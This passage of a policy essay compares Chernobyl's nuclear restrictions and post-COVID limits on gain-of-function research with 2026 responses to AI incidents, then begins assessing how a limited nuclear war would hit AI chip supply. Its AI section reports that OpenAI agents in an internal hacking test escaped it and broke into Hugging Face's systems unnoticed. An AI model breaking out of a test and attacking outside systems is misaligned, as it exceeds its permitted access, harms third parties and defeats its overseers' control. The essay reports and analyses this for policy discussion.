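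The draft warns against taking this number literally, with good reason. The estimate assumes that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown and that the building boom of the 1960s and 1970s would otherwise have continued for almost four decades. It also appears to multiply a benefit per power plant by the number of reactors that were never built, though many plants have several reactors. According to Marginal Revolution, the draft's index of harm from air pollution is also too high, but Chernobyl still killed more people by keeping fossil fuels in use than through radiation.

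Germany is a more direct test because it closed working reactors on known dates. Makarin and colleagues cite research by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that Germany burned more fossil fuel after it shut about half its reactors in 2011, at a cost to society of three to eight billion euros a year.

Stopping new construction may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Owners kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues estimate that after 1986 the average reactor in democracies became nearly four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. Older reactors have more incidents, and newer designs can cool themselves for a time without pumps or operators. Not building reactors also prevents some accidents, but Makarin and colleagues could not quantify that benefit because meltdowns are so rare.

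A halt to frontier AI would do similar harm if the banned models would have helped to find medicines, or if companies kept using older systems with weaker safeguards. A halt could still be worthwhile, because superintelligence might threaten everyone, which no reactor accident could.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| Country | Restriction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its last reactors by 1990 | Voters rejected a return in June 2011, but the government approved a draft law for new reactors in 2025 |
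| Sweden | Decided in 1980 to close all reactors by 2010 | Parliament allowed replacements in 2010, and the government now wants to expand |
| Belgium | Passed a law in 2003 to close all reactors by 2025 | Parliament repealed it in May 2025, after most of the reactors had closed or were about to |
| Switzerland | Voted in 2017 to ban new reactors | The government proposed lifting the ban in August 2025 |
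| Germany | Decided in 2011 to close all reactors | The last three closed in April 2023 |
| Japan | Had no working reactors from 2013 to 2015 | About 15 had restarted by early 2026 |

Sweden changed direction more than once. *The Will of the People* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) describes a new period of limits from 2014, when a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took power. By August 2026 the country had moved from phase-out to expansion, a change that *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026) describes as a policy U-turn. In February 2025 Japan's government dropped its aim of depending less on nuclear power. In January 2026 Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident.

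Some governments have turned back toward nuclear power. Climate change made them want electricity without carbon emissions, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and insecure. But Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and a change in policy does not quickly undo a closure. Germany's reactors are being dismantled, and a country that has built no reactors for thirty years has few engineers who know how to build them.

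Congress attacked American nuclear safety rules in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, and Hinderstein writes that the Trump administration is trying to weaken them again. In SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, the physicist Edwin Lyman criticizes a planned exemption that would let some companies build reactors without thick containment structures if they could show on paper that this was safe. Lovering, in *When Power Becomes a Liability*, thinks such heavy-handed support for nuclear power could revive the anti-nuclear movement.

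AI is now one of the reasons for building reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft, which needs power for its data centres.

### How far the comparison goes

The international agreements after Chernobyl covered notification of accidents, emergency assistance and reactor safety. None limited the number or size of reactors a country could build, so France could join them all and continue its nuclear programme. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell other governments about serious incidents, perhaps with inspections by rival companies on INPO's model. Both would be useful, but a government could accept them without slowing AI development.

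The bans were national decisions, and the countries that made them had other ways to get electricity. Germany had coal, gas and wind, and Italy could import power, much of it from French reactors. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own and kept its nuclear plants. Giving up reactors also did not force a country to rely on a rival, because electricity from gas works just as well in a home. By contrast, if the United States stopped training frontier AI while China continued, Americans who wanted the most capable systems would eventually have to get them from China.

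The fossil-fuel industry gained whenever a reactor wasn't built, and it had the money and political connections to use an accident against nuclear power. No industry of that size would clearly gain from a halt to AI. Some trade unions, publishers and artists might support a halt, but much of the money would be spent opposing it.

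## COVID-19 and the rules on dangerous pathogen research

Nearly seven years after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, whereas the source of Chernobyl's fallout was known within days of the explosion. People who doubt that disasters lead to restraint often cite COVID-19, because the pandemic killed millions and the kind of research that might have caused it is still legal in most of the world.

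The researchers who proposed the eight conditions for a warning shot put COVID-19's toll at 15 to 35 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. The lower end is well supported, since the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, and a 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated 15.9 million for the same period. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) gives at least 20 million deaths for the whole pandemic and more than $10 trillion in economic losses. The upper end is less certain because many countries do not register every death and statisticians have to estimate the rest.

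### Gain-of-function research before 2020

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other germ in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Researchers hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines in advance, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But an altered virus could escape from the laboratory.

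The research became controversial in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. If such a pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 2,000 to 20,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk far smaller.

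In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax, and a government scientist came across forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks. A 2017 framework let agencies fund the work again after an extra review. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that fear of a pandemic starting in a laboratory was mainstream in those years.

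The strictest American measure before COVID-19, a pause on some research, followed accidents that hurt nobody. The government had admitted the mistakes, so nobody disputed what had happened. Scientists had also been debating limits for three years, and the pause affected only a few projects.

### From oversight to a ban on funding

The American government did not rewrite these rules until more than four years after the pandemic began. The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 widened the range of germs and experiments that needed review, but still let agencies fund risky work if they judged that the benefits justified it. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

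Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped taking applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The NIH also planned to suspend projects already under way. The White House had 120 days to write the full policy and missed the deadline by more than ten months.

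The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, or re-creating an extinct one. Agencies may not fund an experiment that aims at any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could also have serious consequences for society. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, an independent panel must review it first. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and an institution can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years over a violation.

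In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. But it bans only funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all American work of this kind would take further legislation. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. A later president could withdraw the policy without congressional approval.

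Some infectious disease experts think the ban goes too far. They worry that limiting carefully regulated research will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

### The Pandemic Agreement

The main international response to COVID-19 has been the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. In it, governments promise to strengthen disease surveillance, vaccination and infection control, but mostly in line with their own laws and "subject to the availability of resources" (WHO, 2025).

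The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not restrict gain-of-function research. A 2023 draft would have had governments apply international standards to laboratories that make organisms more infectious or more deadly, but negotiators dropped that language. The final text lists laboratory safety as one of ten items under prevention. That item covers training, good practice and the safe transport of samples, subject to existing rules.

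The Pandemic Agreement's most specific obligations concern vaccines and medicines. Drug companies that join a new sharing system would give the WHO rapid access to a targeted 20 percent of the products they make to fight a pandemic germ, according to Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security*. The WHO would distribute these products by need. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs.

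Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex and are still arguing about them. Wealthier countries want scientists to get data quickly and easily, as they did in January 2020, when Chinese researchers put the new virus's genome in a public database. Poorer countries then waited for vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed. As a result, they want binding guarantees before they share anything, as KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

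The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) was due in May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without one, and governments now hope to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country has signed the agreement, contrary to KBIA's headline, because it opens for signature only once the annex is adopted. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, which has the new funding ban, left the WHO in January 2026.

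### The argument from COVID-19 to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think this record should worry anyone who expects an AI disaster to bring a halt. Biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks for years before the pandemic. Few scientists do dangerous gain-of-function work, and If Anyone Builds It calls its benefits to date "negligible", so little would have been lost by banning it. They take no position on where the virus came from, but argue that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough for a ban. For example, a 10 percent chance of having caused 20 million deaths equals two million expected deaths. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and they thought political division might have made a ban harder to get.

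If governments would not make the small sacrifice of giving up gain-of-function research, they seem unlikely to give up frontier AI, which would be a far larger one. This is a strong argument, though the small size of the gain-of-function field may also have protected it. Few voters had heard of the research before 2020, and a politician could gain little by banning it.

The argument also depends on the assumption that any laboratory accident involved gain-of-function research. A scientist could instead have caught a natural virus while collecting or storing samples from bats, and the remedy for that would have been stricter safety rules for ordinary work. But COVID-19 did not lead to strict worldwide rules for such work either.

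### Whether anyone knew the cause

One reply is that the pandemic failed as a warning about laboratories because nobody could establish that a laboratory was responsible. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the records it needed. American intelligence agencies have disagreed with one another, mostly holding their conclusions with low confidence. The CIA came to favor a laboratory origin in January 2025, though it did not claim to be sure.

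In a 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a laboratory. Yet Congress had not passed a law by then, so public belief was not enough without a judgement that officials of both parties accepted.

Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory became a partisan question within months. Trump and his allies blamed a Chinese laboratory in the spring of 2020, and many Democrats and scientists dismissed the idea as a conspiracy theory. A politician who proposed stricter laboratory rules could then seem to be taking a side on Trump and China. Republicans, who believed in a leak, eventually wrote the funding ban. The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) reports that Trump's administration says gain-of-function research caused the pandemic through a leak in China. The ban shows that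 a government can act while the cause of a disaster is still disputed, if it is confident enough of its own explanation, but its political opponents may then see less reason to keep the rule.

The ban also makes Yudkowsky and Soares's account, written eleven months earlier, out of date for the United States. China had already passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that tightened control of laboratories and risky biotechnology. Both measures are national, and neither gives other countries a way to check what happens in the laboratories it covers. COVID-19 has therefore led to some restrictions on risky research, but not to the kind of coordinated restriction that a halt to AI would need.

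### Fast on the emergency, slow on the cause

Governments' response to other parts of the pandemic showed that they can act quickly and drastically in a crisis. By early April 2020 they had told about half the world's people to stay at home, at enormous cost. Regulators approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

These measures were all aimed at harm that was already happening. Officials could count deaths each day, see whether a lockdown was working, and lift it when the numbers fell. The success of a ban on risky research is not visible in this way, because nobody can show which pandemic it prevented. Governments might respond to an AI disaster in the same way. They would probably shut down a system that was still doing damage, but limits on the next generation of models would have to compete with repairs for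 money and attention.

Many people were tired of the subject of pandemics by the time governments turned to preventing the next one. The WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023, two years before its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. By then there was a strong backlash in the United States, but people were angrier about lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates than about anything that might have caused the pandemic.

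The policies that survived were mostly about resilience, the ability to cope with the next outbreak wherever it starts. The WHO set up initiatives to strengthen health security, and none of those listed by Hindustan Times restricts research. They include a fund for poorer countries, a centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks, and a programme to spread vaccine technology. Even on resilience, the researchers behind the eight conditions think governments have done surprisingly little, for instance to stockpile masks or monitor sewage for new viruses.

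Choosing resilience was reasonable when nobody knew where the virus came from, since a better vaccine system helps against both natural and laboratory viruses. It also let governments avoid the argument about whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. After an AI-driven blackout, the equivalent would be sturdier power grids and better cyber defences, which would be worth having but would probably do little against superintelligence.

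If somebody used AI to start a pandemic, investigators would have an even harder job. They would have to show that the pathogen was engineered, and then that its maker had relied on an AI model. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversations, or might not want to disclose them.

The American policy of 2026 already separates biology from software in this way. It calls for officials to monitor what AI can do in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. An American scientist may therefore use federal money to design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but not to make it.

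## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did about them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents escaped the test, and neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

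The cause was much clearer than COVID-19's, because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too, and an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, was breached. AI agents also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

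The public suffered little visible harm from any of this. On 9 October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) still described the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as a future event. Criminals were already using AI. Curi cites a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. But people can blame a theft like that on the thief, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

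In November a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the outages increased concern about AI, although the Trump administration insists they were not linked to one another. An event can evidently make people more worried about AI before anyone has shown that AI caused it.

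### What companies and governments did

Most of the responses are voluntary. The binding ones either predate the incidents or deal with a different problem.

| Response | Does it bind anyone? | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter and calls for a slower pace | No | After the July break-in |
| Training pause and a shelved model | No, the company can resume when it likes | After the July break-in |
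| White House Accord | No, six companies joined voluntarily | September 2026 |
| Paris Call | No, it has no clear means of enforcement | November 2026, following talks in June |
| US-China dialogue | No, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other | May 2026 |
| California and New York laws | Yes, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | 2025 |
| US chip rules of 16 November | Yes, they limit Chinese access to advanced chips | They extend controls dating from 2022 |

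OpenAI took the most expensive step by pausing training of its most advanced models. It also shelved a model it had planned to release, and its representatives told reporters they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and other companies. A legal halt would require much the same thing, but OpenAI chose to pause and decides when the pause ends.

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and more than 1,100 AI employees signed an open letter. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the same month, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's safety work, responded that current models pose little risk but that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Common Dreams'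 *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

The companies also have other reasons to sound worried. Analysts and former government evaluators cited by ABC News think the companies want public favour before they sell shares on the stock market, and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the companies are more comfortable discussing extinction than the hacking incidents or the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. A company can believe its warnings and still benefit from them. Supporting a particular bill would be better evidence of its intentions than calling for rules in general.

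President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity from AI a "HOAX" designed to help China, but in September he signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The accord relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for regulation later, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The federal government was already evaluating some companies' models through a small agency that President Biden created in 2023.

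The American laws that bind AI developers come from the states. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model a company may train.

The federal government issued one binding rule in November that could slow AI development, but only in China. It restricts Chinese customers' access to advanced chips, including those they can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule came less than three weeks after a scandal broke over reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers in detail.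 Washington can evidently restrict AI development quickly when it thinks a rival is gaining, and in this case American companies could keep training their models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty participants in Paris to discuss AI safety. The meeting ended with a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). So did four civil-society groups and the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

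The declaration commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to let independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in a way of shutting them down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to give whistleblowers a safe way to report dangers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises a statement from Macron's office, the signatories will also develop a common way to test models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

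None of these promises limits training. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part, according to ABC Color, but Sabah's list of signatories does not include their governments. The meeting followed up on talks between politicians and AI companies at the G7 summit on 17 June, so this effort began before the Hugging Face break-in.

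The Hugging Face break-in did give people a concrete incident to cite. In September, after the attack, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared that humans must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomes such statements in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but asks for much more. He wants governments to require a licence before a company develops a model as well as before it releases one, whereas Hinton's proposed licence covers only release.

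### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. One worry at the time was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month the two leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

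Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the channel in November as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Like the 1963 hotline and the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, the channel does not limit the technology.

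Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

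### Congress before and after the midterms

Congress did very little before the elections. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI proposals in the Senate, none scheduled for a vote. One would require a shutdown mechanism, another deals with safety more generally, and Bernie Sanders's would ban superintelligence. Members had not reached a consensus and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

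Sanders's proposal, which he announced with Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a halt. It would stop "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban building AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a better chance of passing because it has sponsors from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order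 would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

This bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing", and this one began during such a test. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents attacked a real company, but the model would still have been unreleased. A shutdown power like this also does not stop a company from training a more capable system.

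A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing rules. Also bipartisan, it would create federal oversight of frontier AI, but its original text would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The bill grew out of a draft from June, before the break-in. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

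The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the Iran war and concerns about corruption.

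Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met in January, but in late November it was still in committee.

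### What the polls show

In 2023, long before the incidents, 72 percent of 1,001 American voters surveyed wanted to slow AI development, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned the survey. For 2026, The Straits Times reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll results, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports AP-NORC's, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports Politico's. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also reported the Data for Progress poll in its article on the Sanders proposal.

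| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause more advanced models or continue developing them? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
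| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

The questions in this table differ too much to show a trend. Reuters/Ipsos did repeat a question about AI's effect on society. The share of respondents who called the effect negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance, and both surveys came after the July break-in.

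Support also depends on what people think they would have to give up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that made people choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 percent said safe and responsible development mattered more. A politician could cite these results to support a slowdown, but would find it harder to win support for a halt that applied only to American companies.

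The incidents may have made AI more important to voters without changing many voters' views of it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that major companies were calling for a slowdown. There is no equivalent exit poll from before July, so nobody can say how much the issue's importance grew.

### Planning for the day after

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to Curi's report for Axios. They expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly but to struggle because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can already download capable models that no company could recall.

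The companies prepare mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws and policies that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. OpenAI told Curi that it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

In Kingdon's terms, the companies are acting as policy entrepreneurs before the window opens. Sanders and Casar are doing the same with their proposed pause, and Lieu with his proposed shutdown power. The companies would probably prefer outside audits, or more AI to defend against rogue AI. Many cybersecurity professionals consider defensive AI the only workable answer to models already in circulation. After a week without banking, a frightened Congress would probably choose from proposals like these, because it would have no time to write a new one.

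The fossil-fuel industry used Chernobyl against nuclear power, a competitor, but AI companies are preparing to defend their own business. They have good access to politicians and more technical knowledge than almost anyone in Congress. Their proposals could still be good, since a shutdown mechanism has some industry support and might prevent real harm. But their influence makes it less likely that the first law after a disaster would cap or halt AI development.

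The companies may not get their way. A Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties had worked together during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Public anger after a serious attack could also make it politically risky for Congress to follow the companies' advice, particularly if one of them had built the system responsible.

### How good a warning it was

The Hugging Face break-in fits two of the eight conditions for an effective warning shot well. It was timely, because Congress can still regulate models that nobody has built yet, and attribution was about as clear as it could be. The break-in was sudden, but later disclosures came out over months and may have let people get used to such news. It probably surprised most of the public, though specialists had expected something like it.

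The incident had little visceral impact on the public. Most people never see a company's servers, and nobody queued for petrol as they had after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Some backlash followed, but much of the hostility to AI already existed or had more to do with jobs and data centres. Proposals to regulate AI were also available, some with influential sponsors, but none had enough support to overcome a president who opposed regulation.

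One could argue that the warning failed. Every company named in the July and later disclosures is American, yet in early December the United States still had no federal law limiting what they may train. The state laws and the US-China dialogue came before the warning, and the companies' promises are all voluntary. Even the bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure might not cover a repeat of that incident.

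On a more hopeful reading, a break-in with few visible victims helped persuade a leading company to pause training and rival executives to call publicly for regulation. It also gave supporters of a pause an example from outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the response to earlier warning signs as a shrug, but that description no longer fits the companies or several governments. The case that the break-in changed minds is stronger for the companies than for public opinion, which already favored a slowdown in 2023.

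Five months is also short compared with the older cases. The Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo. If a federal AI law took as long as the Oil Pollution Act, it would pass in December 2027, when Trump would still have more than a year left in office and could veto it.

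## What a limited nuclear conflict would do to the AI industry

The damage a nuclear war did to the AI industry would depend more on where the weapons exploded than on how many were used, because a few places make nearly all the world's AI chips.

### Where AI chips come from

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had about 69 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors, South Korea had about 31 percent, and the United States had practically none. The American share has grown since TSMC started production in Arizona at the end of 2024, and the two groups expected it to reach 28 percent by 2032, but Taiwan is still far ahead.

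AI chips also need very fast memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

Most of the finished chips are in data centres in the United States and China. A war elsewhere could stop the supply of new chips, but the existing ones would keep running.

### One or a few detonations in Europe

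If Russia used a small nuclear weapon against troops in open country, it might kill a few thousand people or fewer, but it could kill far more in a city. *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a bomb about as powerful as Hiroshima's, exploding over the most crowded part of urban Pakistan, would kill about 700,000 people and injure another 300,000. European cities are mostly less crowded, so the toll there would probably be lower.

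A few burning cities would not cause a famine. Under Toon and colleagues' assumptions, a fire like Hiroshima's in a very crowded city would send up roughly 100,000 tonnes of soot. The main famine estimates start at five million tonnes.

A limited nuclear war would affect the AI industry mainly through financial markets and trade. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, considers four scenarios, including a single detonation. It warns that supply chains, finance and communications are so interconnected that a local shock could spread widely, but it does not estimate how much damage any of the scenarios would do.

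Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 offers some evidence of how a war could affect the AI industry, although neither side has used nuclear weapons. Two Ukrainian companies had supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers need for their lasers, and both stopped work. Neon prices rose steeply, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, and investment in AI boomed.

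A nuclear detonation would frighten investors. AI developers spend borrowed and invested money years before they expect to earn it back, so a long market panic could stop them building new data centres, though it would not destroy existing ones. A war that spread far enough west to interrupt ASML's deliveries of chipmaking machines would be more serious, because chip factories could keep using the machines they had but would struggle to expand or get spare parts.

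### An exchange between India and Pakistan

Toon and colleagues imagine a war that begins with a terrorist attack on the Indian government. Indian tanks cross the border, and Pakistan uses ten small nuclear weapons against them on its own soil. Within a week the two countries have exploded 250 weapons over each other's urban areas and 85 elsewhere.

This scenario is larger than the limited conflicts considered here, and it assumes that India and Pakistan would each have 250 warheads by 2025, when the usual estimates were about 180 for India and 170 for Pakistan. A war with 50 weapons on each side is closer to the definition of a limited conflict, and Toon and colleagues estimate that it would kill about 27 million people immediately.

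Several of the same scientists later used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve.

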